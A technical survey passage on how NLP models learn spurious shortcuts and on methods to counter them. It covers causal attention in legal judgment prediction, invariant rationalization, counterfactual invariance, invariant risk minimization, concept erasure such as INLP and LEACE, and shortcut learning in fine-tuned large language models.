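Both versions of the paper also recommend a higher α when the extraction tool is more accurate. But at α = 1 the formula reduces to ordinary attention and ignores the graph, so a more accurate tool should mean a lower α. The model might still learn to compensate for these flaws during training, or benefit from the rescaling for other reasons, so the results matter more than the formula.

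### Results on legal texts

Chen and colleagues used about 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR). In Task A, a model predicts which articles of the human rights convention the court found that a state had violated. In Task B, it predicts which violations the applicants alleged. A third dataset, LEDGAR, contains 80,000 contract provisions in 100 categories. None of these datasets involves sentencing, so the experiments don't test the gender example.

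The table gives F1 scores in percent. Micro-F1 pools all the predictions, while macro-F1 gives each article or category the same weight.

| Dataset and measure | BERT | Legal-BERT | CIESAM | CASAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECtHR A, micro-F1 | 71.1 | 72.3 | 73.4 | 73.8 |
| ECtHR A, macro-F1 | 61.2 | 66.0 | 67.4 | 68.5 |
| ECtHR B, micro-F1 | 79.2 | 80.6 | 81.0 | 81.4 |
| ECtHR B, macro-F1 | 72.1 | 75.2 | 76.7 | 76.0 |
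| LEDGAR, micro-F1 | 88.0 | 88.2 | 88.7 | 88.7 |
| LEDGAR, macro-F1 | 82.1 | 81.9 | 83.6 | 83.5 |

Both methods beat Legal-BERT on every measure, but not by much. CASAM gains 1.5 points of micro-F1 on Task A and 0.5 on LEDGAR. CIESAM has the higher macro-F1 on two of the three datasets, which doesn't fit the claim that CASAM does better because it captures causality more fully.

The text of the 2024 version gives CASAM's gains over Legal-BERT on Task A as 3.8 and 4.5 points, but the table implies 1.5 and 2.5. Subtracting the gains in the text from CASAM's scores gives 70.0 and 64.0 for Legal-BERT, and the same calculation for CIESAM in 2022 gives the same numbers. Chen and colleagues therefore probably calculated the gains from a different set of Legal-BERT results. The two micro-F1 scores for Legal-BERT differ by 2.3 points, which is more than CASAM's 1.5-point lead over the higher one.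 Chen and colleagues report no variation between runs, so chance could explain much of the improvement.

The 2024 version adds a test without causal attention, but its scores are identical to Legal-BERT's, so it adds no information. A more useful control would connect the same number of word pairs at random. If that helped as much, the extracted triples would not be the reason for the gain.

### Does Legal-BERT depend on function words?

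Chen and colleagues saw signs that Legal-BERT relies on non-causal information. In one case, masking a square bracket changed its prediction from no violation to violations of several articles. To look for a pattern, they masked each word in turn, measured how far the score for the correct label fell, and collected the 5% of words with the largest drops. The most common of these were "the", the period, "of" and other function words and punctuation marks.

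These are also the most common words in any English text, so the list needs a baseline, as did Du and colleagues' figures for MultiNLI. Chen and colleagues point out that the important words follow the same frequency distribution as the training data. They take this as a sign of bias, but a random 5% of the words would follow that distribution too.

They also made eight kinds of small edits that legal experts thought would rarely or never change the judgment. The table shows how often, in percent, five of these edits changed a model's prediction on Task A.

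| Edit | Legal-BERT | CIESAM | CASAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask any single word | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Mask a function word | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Mask a punctuation mark | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Mask an article | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Mask a preposition | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

Legal-BERT's highest rate across the eight edits is 0.34%. By these rates, CIESAM was less stable than Legal-BERT under every edit. Yet according to the text of the 2022 paper, irrelevant changes alter at least 14.40% of Legal-BERT's judgments on this task, and both new methods are at least 14 points better.

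The two figures could be compatible if they measure different things. If each edit has a 0.2% chance of changing a prediction, and the researchers try about 78 edits on each case, at least one edit will change the prediction in roughly 14.4% of cases. Chen and colleagues don't say that they counted this way.

The 2024 version no longer contains the 14.40% claim. It reports instead that Legal-BERT changes at most 11.27% of its predictions, the figure for masking any single word on LEDGAR. This edit can remove the word that determines the category, so the 11.27% does not measure reliance on irrelevant words. Chen and colleagues note that masking "agriculture" can make a provision hard even for people to classify. They also write that CASAM keeps more than 99% of its predictions on all three datasets, but on LEDGAR it kept only 89.7% when they masked any single word and 96.2% when they masked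 a function word.

Unchanged predictions after such edits are weak evidence, because a model that always gives the same answer would keep 100% of its predictions. A model that classifies cases by writing style could also pass, since masking one "the" in a long description hardly changes the style.

### Judging words by what replaces them

*A Causal Legal Reasoning Method for Judicial Subjective Questions* uses a definition closer to Eisenstein's. It defines a key legal fact as one that would alter the legal conclusion if it changed while the other core conditions stayed roughly the same. By this test, the refusal to reimburse the applicant could be causal whatever its grammatical form. A language model can apply the test to each fact, but its judgments may be wrong.

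Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, approximate such a test with texts that already exist. As in their work on automatic edits, they look for pairs of sentences with similar contexts but different words. In film reviews, "it's refreshing to see a movie that" is positive and matches "it's rare to see a movie that", which is negative. "Under the direction of Spielberg" matches "under the direction of Kevin", and both are positive. With labels of +1 and −1, the estimated effect of a word *w* is

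$$\tau_w = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{s \,\ni\, w} (y_s - y_{s^*})$$

where *N* is the number of sentences *s* that contain the word and *s*\* is the best match for each. The first pair contributes 2 to the sum for "refreshing", and the second contributes 0 to the sum for "Spielberg".

Good matches don't always exist, so this average can mislead. Wang and Culotta therefore also record how similar the contexts are, and train a small classifier to predict from all these measurements whether a word is spurious or genuine. They had people label 100 to 270 words per dataset to train it. On film reviews, the classifier gave more weight to the quality of the matches than to the estimated effect.

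The classifier was moderately good at separating spurious words from genuine ones when all of them strongly predicted the label. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random spurious word above a random genuine one, was between 0.657 and 0.823 on four datasets of reviews and online comments, compared with 0.5 for guessing. When it was trained on one dataset and tested on another for the same task, the AUC was between 0.699 and 0.744. One of its mistakes was classifying "parasites" as a spurious sign of toxicity.

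As expected, removing the words most likely to be spurious helped the sentiment classifier on sentences where such a word points to the wrong label, such as a negative review that mentions Spielberg. Its AUC on these rose by up to 20 points for film reviews and 30 for Kindle reviews. On sentences where the word points to the right label, AUC fell by about 20 points. These sentences were more common, so performance on both kinds together gradually declined.

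This is stronger evidence against a shortcut than a small gain on an ordinary test set, because it comes from examples on which the shortcut fails. But the method classifies each word only once for the whole dataset, even though "joke" is positive in "he always tells funny jokes" and negative in "this movie is a joke". A word like "not" matters but needs context, so neither deleting it nor using it without restriction is right.

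### Learning which passage to keep

Rationale extraction decides separately for each text which part to use. One model, the generator, selects a short passage *Z* from the text *X*, and another, the predictor, infers the label from *Z* alone. The two models train together to maximize accuracy. Unlike CASAM, this approach hides the rest of the text from the predictor.

The generator is trained to select the passages that best predict the label, whether or not they are causal. *Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with beer reviews that have separate scores for smell, taste and other aspects. A beer that smells good usually tastes good too, so the generator can select a passage about taste to predict a high score for smell.

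Chang and colleagues' remedy is to divide the data into environments, such as brands of beer, in which the features have different frequencies. Their example has three yes-or-no features. $X_1$, the passage about smell, affects the score $Y$. $X_2$, the overall verdict, depends on $Y$, and $X_3$, the passage about taste, is connected to the score only through the other two features. They choose the probabilities so that each feature predicts the score with 90% accuracy in the first environment. In the second, they change only the share of beers with a positive passage about smell, from 50% to 60%.

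| Feature | Accuracy in environment 1 (feature positive / negative) | Accuracy in environment 2 (feature positive / negative) |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ (smell) | 90% / 90% | 90% / 90% |
| $X_2$ (overall) | 90% / 90% | 92.6% / 86.7% |
| $X_3$ (taste) | 90% / 90% | 91.2% / 88.3% |

Only the causal feature has the same relation to the label in both environments. Chang and colleagues therefore look for the most informative passage *Z* for which the environment *E* adds nothing:

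$$\max_{Z} \; I(Y; Z) \quad \text{such that} \quad Y \perp E \mid Z$$

Here *I* measures how much *Z* reveals about *Y*, and ⊥ means "is independent of". To enforce the condition, they train two predictors that both see the passage, only one of which also knows the environment. If their losses are $L_i$ without this knowledge and $L_e$ with it, the generator minimizes

$$L_i + \lambda\, h(L_i - L_e)$$

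where *h* increases with the gap. If knowing the environment helps, the passage probably contains a shortcut, and the generator has to choose another.

The gap can be very small. With equal numbers of examples from both environments, knowing the environment lowers the loss of a predictor based on $X_2$ from about 0.324 to 0.323. The method would need a lot of data to detect this difference reliably. Chang and colleagues point out that real environments would also differ in other ways, which would make the gap larger.

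One experiment added a comma or a period to film reviews as a shortcut. The mark agreed with the label in 90% of one training environment and 70% of the other, but in only 10% and 30% of the test reviews. Standard rationale extraction included the mark in 78% of the passages it selected and scored 72.3% on the test. The new method never included it and scored 87.1%.

The beer reviews contain natural correlations. The table compares passages of 20 words with human annotations of the right sentences, using F1 in percent.

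| Aspect | Standard extraction | Invariant extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 12.3 | 53.5 |
| Aroma | 34.3 | 42.6 |
| Palate | 21.6 | 48.0 |

The methods differed by less than four points in accuracy on validation reviews, so accuracy alone would hardly have shown which method had found the right passages. The comparison is the best direct evidence among these methods that a program can separate causal text from correlated text, although even the better method often chose the wrong words.

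*Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization* (2021) applies the approach to toxic comments, assuming that only causes predict toxicity equally well in every environment. Whether such an assumption holds depends largely on the environments. If SNLI workers in every environment use "not" for contradictions equally often, the method keeps this shortcut. If one website's moderators are stricter than another's, the same insult is more likely to count as toxic there, and the method may reject the insult even though it is causal.

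### Causal graphs from legal factors

Liang, Ma and Zhu (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Causal Structure Disambiguation and Factor Extraction for Legal Judgment Prediction*, return to legal texts and replace the grammatical criterion with estimates of causal effects. They note that general extraction tools often miss or misread key elements of legal language. Their method has four stages:

1. A keyword program proposes terms from the case descriptions. A language model with access to a legal dictionary keeps the terms that matter for the charges in question, and a clustering program merges synonyms such as "steal" and "pilfer".
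2. A causal discovery algorithm looks for statistical dependencies between these terms and the charges. It often can't determine the direction of an arrow, because A → B and B → A can fit the same data equally well. The language model chooses the more plausible direction, and a fixed rule forbids arrows from charges to facts.
3. The program samples several graphs. For each, it estimates how much the presence of a term changes the probability of a charge by comparing cases that are otherwise similar. It then averages the estimates, giving more weight to graphs that fit the data better.
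4. A small language model, ALBERT, learns to predict the charge while a penalty pulls its attention toward the terms with strong effects.

If $a_i$ is the attention weight of word *i* and $g_i$ its estimated effect, scaled relative to the other words, the training loss is

$$L = L_{\text{cross}} + \lambda \sum_i (a_i - g_i)^2$$

where $L_{\text{cross}}$ is the ordinary loss. The penalty applies to the final weights and not to the scores, so it avoids CASAM's problem with negative numbers. It still can't confine the model to causal information, because the attention layer comes after ALBERT's encoder, which has already mixed information from different words.

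The averaging step may also have less effect than intended, because a single graph may determine nearly the whole average. Liang and colleagues weight each graph by $e^{-\text{BIC}}$, where BIC is a measure of poor fit. If one graph's BIC is only 10 lower than another's, it gets about 22,000 times the weight.

The table shows accuracy in percent on three Chinese datasets and two English ones. LEVEN covers legal events, QA covers legal questions, CAIL covers easily confused criminal charges, and Overruling covers whether a sentence overturns a precedent. The table includes a rerun of CASAM.

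| Model | LEVEN | QA | CAIL | LEDGAR | Overruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 72.4 | 78.6 | 88.5 | 87.0 | 95.7 |
| CASAM | 71.1 | 81.4 | 86.2 | 87.2 | 92.8 |
| Best other earlier model | 74.1 | 83.9 | 88.8 | 87.3 | 96.6 |
| Liang and colleagues | 74.3 | 85.7 | 89.3 | 88.3 | 97.1 |

CASAM did worse than plain BERT on three of the five datasets. The rerun isn't a replication of the original experiments, since only LEDGAR appears in both and extraction may work less well in Chinese. But it gives no reason to expect CASAM's small gains to extend to other legal texts.

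The new method was the most accurate on every dataset, but it beat the best earlier model by at most 1.9 points. On CAIL, accuracy fell from 89.3% to 87.3% without the language model's selection of terms, and to 86.2% without the attention penalty. Liang and colleagues also ran the kind of control that the CASAM experiments lacked, in which they added as many arrows at random as the language model had chosen. Accuracy was lower for all five groups of charges, so the content of the graph seems to matter, not just its size.

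It is less certain whether the graph is causally correct. Liang and colleagues checked that the estimated effects stayed stable when they added a random variable or used part of the data, and that the effects fell to almost zero when they replaced a term with noise. A spurious term could pass all three checks if an unrecorded common cause linked it to the charge. The test cases also come from the same datasets as the training cases, so a model could gain accuracy by using shortcuts more effectively. The researchers perturbed the graphs but did not test the model on cases where a known shortcut fails.

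Similar methods for larger language models also have to find the causal words. *Learning to Focus* (2025) detects what it calls confounding tokens and masks them before a smaller model learns from a larger one. *CAT* (2025) steers attention toward causal words and, unlike the legal experiments, includes tests in which the shortcut no longer works. In its synthetic task, cancer risk depends only on certain factors, but other factors are correlated with them in the training data. A model with ordinary training reached 90% accuracy on data like the training data but did poorly once the researchers removed this correlation. Stronger steering increased attention to the causal words and seemed to improve generalization. The researchers knew which words were causal because they wrote the task's rules, but nobody knows this with the same certainty for a court case.

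## Can a model be trained to ignore a known feature?

Training data alone can't show which of two features is causal. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 beer reviews, each review gives an overall score and either praises or criticizes the smell and the taste.

| The review praises | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Smell and taste | 405 | 5 |
| Smell only | 45 | 45 |
| Taste only | 45 | 45 |
| Neither | 5 | 405 |

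Two causal graphs fit these numbers equally well:

$$\text{smell} \rightarrow \text{score} \rightarrow \text{taste} \qquad\qquad \text{taste} \rightarrow \text{score} \rightarrow \text{smell}$$

In the first graph, reviewers choose a score that matches the smell 90% of the time, then describe the taste to match the score 90% of the time. In the second, smell and taste swap roles, so smell is causal in the first graph but a shortcut in the second. Each row of the table has the same probability under both graphs (for example, 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 40.5% for the 405 reviews), so collecting more reviews from this source would never show which graph is correct.

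Outside information can settle the question. One kind is an intervention, such as a brewer changing the smell at random. The first graph then predicts high scores for 90% of the good-smelling beers and 10% of the others, while the second predicts 50% for both. Another kind is data from a second environment, such as a site whose beers smell better. As in the earlier example of invariant rationalization, the score's link to its cause would stay the same there, while its link to its effect would change. A person can also decide that one feature should not matter, and label its value in each example.

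### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from such feature labels. Let *Z* be the feature to ignore and *X*(*z*) the text as it would have been if *Z* had the value *z* and everything else were equal. A model *f* is counterfactually invariant to *Z* if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

For example, replacing "Adam Sandler" with "Hugh Grant" in a film review suggests a different genre but should not change the predicted rating.

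Nobody observes both versions of a text, so Veitch and colleagues looked for a condition that developers can check in ordinary data. An invariant model can use only the part of the text that *Z* doesn't affect. Whether that part correlates with *Z* depends on how the data arose.

A film critic forms an opinion before writing the review, so the label causes the text. If romances get higher ratings than horror films, a good model will predict higher ratings for romances. But among reviews with the same true rating, its predictions should not depend on genre.

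When readers vote on whether a product review is helpful, the text causes the label. Suppose people who buy books write more positive reviews and also vote more generously. The type of product then confounds sentiment and helpfulness. How well a review is argued is unrelated to its sentiment, so a model that judges the argument should give positive and negative reviews the same range of scores. Among reviews voted helpful, however, the model will score negative ones higher, because they had less support from generous book buyers and are therefore probably better argued.

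| Causal structure | Condition on the model |
|---|---|
| The label causes the text | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ |
| The text causes the label, with confounding but no selection | $f(X) \perp Z$ |
| The text causes the label, with selection but no confounding | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ |

The last row also requires the association to be purely spurious, meaning that the rest of the text adds no information about the label once *Z* and the part of the text unaffected by *Z* are known. Fairness research calls the condition without *Y* demographic parity and the one with *Y* equalized odds, and the two are generally incompatible.

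To enforce a condition, Veitch and colleagues add a penalty to the usual loss. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions that training can estimate from each batch of examples. If $P_z$ is the distribution of the model's outputs for texts with *Z* = *z*, and $P_{z,y}$ the distribution for texts that also have the label *y*, the two penalties are

$$\text{marginal: } \text{MMD}(P_0, P_1) \qquad\qquad \text{conditional: } \sum_{y} \text{MMD}(P_{0,y}, P_{1,y})$$

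### Enforcing the wrong condition

Workers wrote the hypotheses in NLI datasets to fit a label, so the label causes the text and the conditional penalty is the right one. In the invented dataset of 1,000 pairs, a perfect model predicts "contradiction" for 83% of the pairs with a negation word and 39% of the others. It meets the conditional requirement because it treats all contradictions alike and all other pairs alike, but it violates the marginal requirement that the two percentages be equal. The way to make them equal with the fewest errors is to mislabel about 105 of the 200 contradictions with negation, which lowers accuracy on that group to 47%. The model would have to detect negation to pick out these pairs, so the marginal penalty rewards using the feature it should ignore.

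Veitch and colleagues' experiments with BERT on MultiNLI support this. The conditional penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy and slightly lowered overall accuracy, while the marginal penalty did not improve worst-group accuracy. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave every pair the same label, and its worst-group accuracy fell to zero.

Another experiment used Amazon reviews with a planted shortcut, in which one of two meaningless suffixes was attached to very common words such as "the". The suffix agreed with the label in only 30% of the training reviews, so it was evidence for the opposite label. After training, swapping the suffixes changed 1.4% of predictions with the conditional penalty. With the marginal penalty, the lowest rate was 2.8%, and reaching it made accuracy very low.

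They also tested sentiment as the feature to ignore, by swapping positive and negative adjectives in product reviews. When the task was to predict whether readers found a review helpful, where the text causes the label, the marginal penalty made the model less sensitive to the swaps. When the task was to predict whether a product belonged to the "Clothing" category, where the label causes the text, the same penalty made the model more sensitive than ordinary training did.

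The matching penalty also helped when the researchers changed the correlation between sentiment and label in the test data. An ordinary model for predicting helpfulness did worse than chance when the share of reviews whose sentiment and label agreed rose from 30% to 80%. However, the researchers created this correlation themselves, by requiring different numbers of votes from positive and negative reviews, and real confounding may not fit a single row of the table as closely.

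The conditions are also weaker than invariance, because a model can meet them even if changing *Z* raises its score for half of the texts and lowers it for the other half. The weaker requirement is an advantage for negation, where strict invariance would do harm, as an earlier section explained.

Even when strict invariance is reasonable, it can exclude useful evidence. Suppose "hilarious" appears only in positive reviews of comedies. Changing the genre would remove the word, so a model that is invariant to genre can't use it, although it always indicates a positive review. The method also assumes that the part of the text unaffected by *Z* is independent of *Z*, apart from the links in the table. This is false in the earlier example where male robbers cause more serious damage, and a marginal penalty for gender would stop the model from making full use of the damage as evidence.

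### Invariant risk minimization

If nobody has identified the shortcut, developers can try using training data from several environments instead. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of pictures in which 80% of the cows stand on grass in one country and 90% in another. The link between cows and grass varies by country, but the link between cows and their shape should not.

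Their numerical example has a cause $X_1$ and an effect $X_2$ of the outcome *Y*:

$$X_1 = \varepsilon_1, \qquad Y = X_1 + \varepsilon_2, \qquad X_2 = Y + \varepsilon_3$$

The first two noise terms have variance σ², which differs between environments, and the third has variance 1. The table gives the least-squares regression weights.

| Features used | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
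| $X_2$ only | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| Both ($X_1$, $X_2$) | 0.091, 0.909 | 0.048, 0.952 |

Only the regression on the cause has the same weight in both environments. Pooling the data doesn't find that regression, because the weight on $X_2$ stays between 0.909 and 0.952 however much each environment counts. Arjovsky and colleagues show that minimizing the worst environment's error has the same limitation, since it amounts to minimizing a weighted average of the environments' errors.

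Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for a representation Φ of the input on which a single classifier *w* is optimal in every environment. If $R^e$ is the average loss in environment *e*, the problem is

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{such that } w \text{ minimizes } R^e(w \circ \Phi) \text{ for every } e$$

This is hard to solve for a neural network, so they propose a practical version, IRMv1, in which Φ is the whole model and *w* is just a number that multiplies its output:

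$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

*Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) explains that the penalty is large if the model would fit the labels in some environment better with all its outputs there more confident, or all less confident. A shortcut that is right 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in another requires different levels of confidence in the two, so a model that relies on it alone can't avoid the penalty in both.

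*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) examines when invariant risk minimization (IRM) works, using a core feature and a shortcut that each have the values +1 and −1. In the first case, the core feature predicts the label correctly 75% of the time. The shortcut is correct 90% and 80% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) follows the shortcut and gets 90% of the test examples wrong, while both IRM and its practical version follow the core feature.

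In the second case, the core feature is right 90% of the time. The shortcut is right 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other, but only 10% in the test. "Linear IRM" is the version of IRM that IRMv1 approximates. The losses are half the average squared error.

| Method | Output when both features are +1 | Output when core is +1 and shortcut −1 | Training losses | Test loss |
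|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15, 0.17 | 0.38 |

Linear IRM depends on the shortcut even more than ERM does. Its penalty only requires the average of *f*(*x*)*y* to equal the average of *f*(*x*)² in each environment. The model in the last row meets this requirement because it is too confident when the features agree and too cautious when they disagree, and the two errors cancel. Both averages change linearly with the shortcut's reliability, so a model that meets the requirement in these two environments also meets it in any other where only that reliability differs, and adding more such environments would not help.

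Large models can also keep the invariant risk minimization (IRM) penalty low while relying on spurious features. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) notes that when there are many features, a model can reach zero training error using only the spurious ones, and the penalty may then fail to rule it out. This is a serious problem for a model like BERT, which can fit nearly every training example. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs a model that matches the invariant solution on almost all training inputs and the empirical risk minimization (ERM) solution elsewhere. Its penalty is tiny, but it behaves like the ERM solution on data far from the training environments.

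Results in practice are mixed. One programmer's *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization* came close to the original results on handwritten digits whose color is a shortcut, with over 60% test accuracy, but only after much tuning. Training was unstable, and too strong a penalty made the model give every image the same output. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) compared two ways of training IRMv1 on two versions of such digits. The first method had a loss of 0.69 on all training and test sets, the same as a model that always answers 50%. The second method did better than ERM on both test sets, and a different invariance penalty did better still.

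Guo, Zhang and colleagues report in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* that IRM can do much worse when the spurious correlation is strong, which is when developers need it most. Kamath and colleagues also cite a comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz in which ERM did as well as the best methods designed for new environments. This evidence comes from theory, synthetic data and images. The most encouraging result with environments for text is still invariant rationalization's choice of passages in beer reviews.

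### Removing the feature from the representation

Another approach leaves the training procedure alone and edits the vectors inside the trained model. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced the iterative null-space projection (INLP) described earlier. In each round, a linear classifier with weights *w* learns to detect the feature, and the method removes the direction it uses by multiplying every vector by

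$$P = I - \frac{w w^\top}{\lVert w \rVert^2}$$

After the last round, developers retrain the model's last layer on the edited vectors.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on tweets labeled for sentiment and dialect (African American or Standard American English). They varied the share of African American English among the positive tweets and set its share among the negative tweets to 100% minus that figure. The gap in the table is the difference between the two dialects in how often the model correctly predicts a tweet's sentiment.

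| Share among positive tweets | Accuracy before / after INLP | Gap before / after INLP |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% / 75% | 0.19 / 0.16 |
| 60% | 78% / 74% | 0.29 / 0.22 |
| 70% | 81% / 66% | 0.38 / 0.24 |
| 80% | 84% / 67% | 0.45 / 0.15 |

Some loss of accuracy is expected, because dialect helps predict sentiment in the unbalanced data. But the 67% accuracy after INLP is well below the 76% the model reached when dialect was no help, so INLP probably removed evidence about sentiment too. INLP also protects only against linear classifiers. After 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors, a linear classifier could no longer detect gender, but a small neural network still detected it with 85.0% accuracy.

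Later methods remove less. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that removing the single direction between the two groups' averages protected about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the other information less. *LEACE* (2023) gives the mathematical reason. No linear classifier can beat a constant guess at detecting a feature, under any of the usual losses, if and only if every value of the feature has the same average vector. The method makes the smallest change that achieves this, measured by average squared distance. For a feature with two values, its formula reduces to

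$$r(x) = x - \frac{d^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)}{d^\top \Sigma^{-1} d}\, d$$

where μ is the average of all vectors, Σ is their covariance (which must be invertible here), and *d* is the difference between the two groups' averages. The fraction estimates from the vector how strongly the feature is present, and the formula moves the vector along *d* by that amount.

When researchers used LEACE to erase gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies, the accuracy of predicting a person's profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. The average gap between women and men in how often the model correctly predicted their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 after the researchers refitted the classifier on the edited vectors. LEACE makes the average vectors for women and men equal over all biographies, but not necessarily within each profession, so the new classifier could still treat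 women and men in the same profession differently.

The guarantee also doesn't cover ranking. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can still be useful for ranking when the groups' averages are equal. Suppose one group always scores 0, while the other scores 1 three quarters of the time and −3 otherwise. Both average 0, but a random member of the second group outranks a member of the first 75% of the time.

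### When removal harms the task

Making the averages equal over the whole dataset is a linear version of the marginal condition, which is the wrong one for NLI. Suppose a model represents each invented pair by two numbers. One is +1 for contradictions and −1 for other pairs, and the other records whether there is a negation word. A clean classifier uses only the first number. Applying LEACE to remove negation changes that number as follows:

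| Pair | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction with negation | 1 | 0.33 |
| Contradiction without negation | 1 | 1.21 |
| Other with negation | −1 | −1.67 |
| Other without negation | −1 | −0.79 |

Before the edit, a negation word didn't affect the score. Now it lowers the score by 0.88, because contradictions are more common among the negated pairs and the edit makes the average score the same with and without negation. The classifier still gets every pair right in this noise-free example, but with real data it would misclassify borderline contradictions that contain negation. This may partly explain why BERT scored about 15 points lower on MultiNLI after LEACE was applied in the UNMASK experiments.

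Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, had already found a related problem in INLP. They prove that a classifier trained to detect a feature can also use task information, even if the feature's own direction would give 100% accuracy. As with the max-margin classifiers discussed earlier, a correlated feature lets the classifier increase its margin on the hardest examples.

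The projection then mixes the task with the feature. Suppose each text has a task value and a feature value, and the detector weights them 0.6 and 0.8. Two texts with the same task value of 1 and feature values of 2 and −2 have task values of −0.32 and 1.6 after the projection. A classifier that ignored the feature before the projection now gives them opposite labels.

To test this in practice, Kumar and colleagues trained RoBERTa models only on examples with the same value of the unwanted feature. The feature can't help such a model predict labels during training, so removing it should change nothing. On MultiNLI, with negation as the feature, INLP eventually reduced this clean model to random guessing at every level of correlation between negation and contradiction that they tested, except zero. The number of projections alone therefore can't explain the damage. On two sets of tweets, accuracy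 fell below 60% whenever there was a correlation.

Stopping INLP early doesn't solve the problem. In a synthetic task where the feature agreed with the label 80% of the time, the classifier's accuracy began to drop after about seven rounds. By then, changing the feature in the input shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP. A drop in accuracy after removal is therefore weak evidence that the original model relied on the feature.

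Kumar and colleagues found similar problems with adversarial removal, which trains the model so that a second classifier can't detect the feature. On MultiNLI it reduced reliance on negation but didn't eliminate it. On the tweets it made no significant difference, and it could also make a clean model start using the feature. The second classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to whether the model uses the feature. If negation and contradiction agree in 80% of the examples, the classifier can detect negation with 80% accuracy from a perfectly clean prediction of contradiction.

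These experiments mostly kept the final classifier fixed, whereas Ravfogel and colleagues retrain it after the last projection. Retraining can correct some of the mixing, but it can't recover information that INLP has deleted. LEACE avoids the gradual deletion because it removes only one direction for a two-valued feature, but it can still mix the feature into the task, as the table shows. As a minimum test of any removal method, Kumar and colleagues suggest checking that it does not make a clean model depend on the feature.

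Recent methods try to remove a feature while preserving information about the task. SPLINCE removes a feature as LEACE does, but preserves the covariance between the vectors and the task label. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) derives both methods as special cases of one framework. But SPLINCE still makes the averages equal over the whole dataset, so it can't leave the clean score in the NLI example unchanged. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* considers requiring equal averages within each task class instead, much like the conditional penalty of Veitch and colleagues. This would leave the clean score unchanged, because contradictions with and without negation already have the same value.

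Applying a condition within each class may not be enough by itself. In their tweet experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues trained each of INLP's classifiers on examples from a single class, but accuracy still fell from 84% to 67% in the most unbalanced data.

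## Do large language models still learn shortcuts from imbalanced data?

The standard version of BERT has 110 million parameters. Large language models have billions, learn from far more text, and can often do a task before being fine-tuned on it. Recent experiments suggest that a model that already recognizes a positive review only partly ignores a coincidence in a few thousand training examples. These experiments cover models with up to 70 billion parameters and some larger commercial ones, but none released in 2026.

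### Restaurant reviews that mention ambiance

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, created a shortcut by choosing which restaurant reviews to train on:

| | Positive review | Negative review |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions ambiance | Training | Test |
| Doesn't mention ambiance | Test | Training |

They fine-tuned seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to rate a review's sentiment with a number. They used LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The rule "ambiance means positive" was correct for all 2,019 training reviews, so the models had no example from which to learn that it was wrong.

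On the 4,279 test reviews, where the rule always fails, the models followed it 40.3% of the time on average. A model that used only the rule would have followed it every time. Pretraining is the most likely reason they didn't, since they had learned a lot about sentiment before they saw these reviews.

The 40.3% reflects more than the shortcut, because a model without it would also misjudge some reviews. Africa and Mani give no figure for the models before fine-tuning. They also excluded runs in which fine-tuning failed to produce the shortcut, which raises the average.

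They then tested whether training the models to be more consistent, for instance by fine-tuning them on their own most confident answers, would reduce their reliance on the shortcut. Reliance fell in 86 of 173 runs, about what one would expect from chance. It fell in nine of the ten runs with 70-billion-parameter models, and the average drop across all ten was 25.5 percentage points. But those ten runs started from only two fine-tuned models, so they are weak evidence that size makes a difference.

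### Naming the shortcut in the training prompt

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) had earlier used the same shortcut with Llama 3 8B Instruct. Its prompts also listed the topics of each review, such as "ambiance" or "food", which made the shortcut easier to find. Training on these data lowered accuracy on test reviews with the opposite correlation.

One remedy is to tell the model to use the shortcut during training. Every training prompt includes an instruction to give higher scores to reviews that mention ambiance, and the test prompts leave it out. The best wording of the instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut.

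This probably works for the same reason as product of experts, with the instruction acting as the bias-only model. If the instruction alone raises the probability of the correct score from 0.5 to 0.9, the error signal the example contributes to the weight update drops from 0.5 to 0.1.

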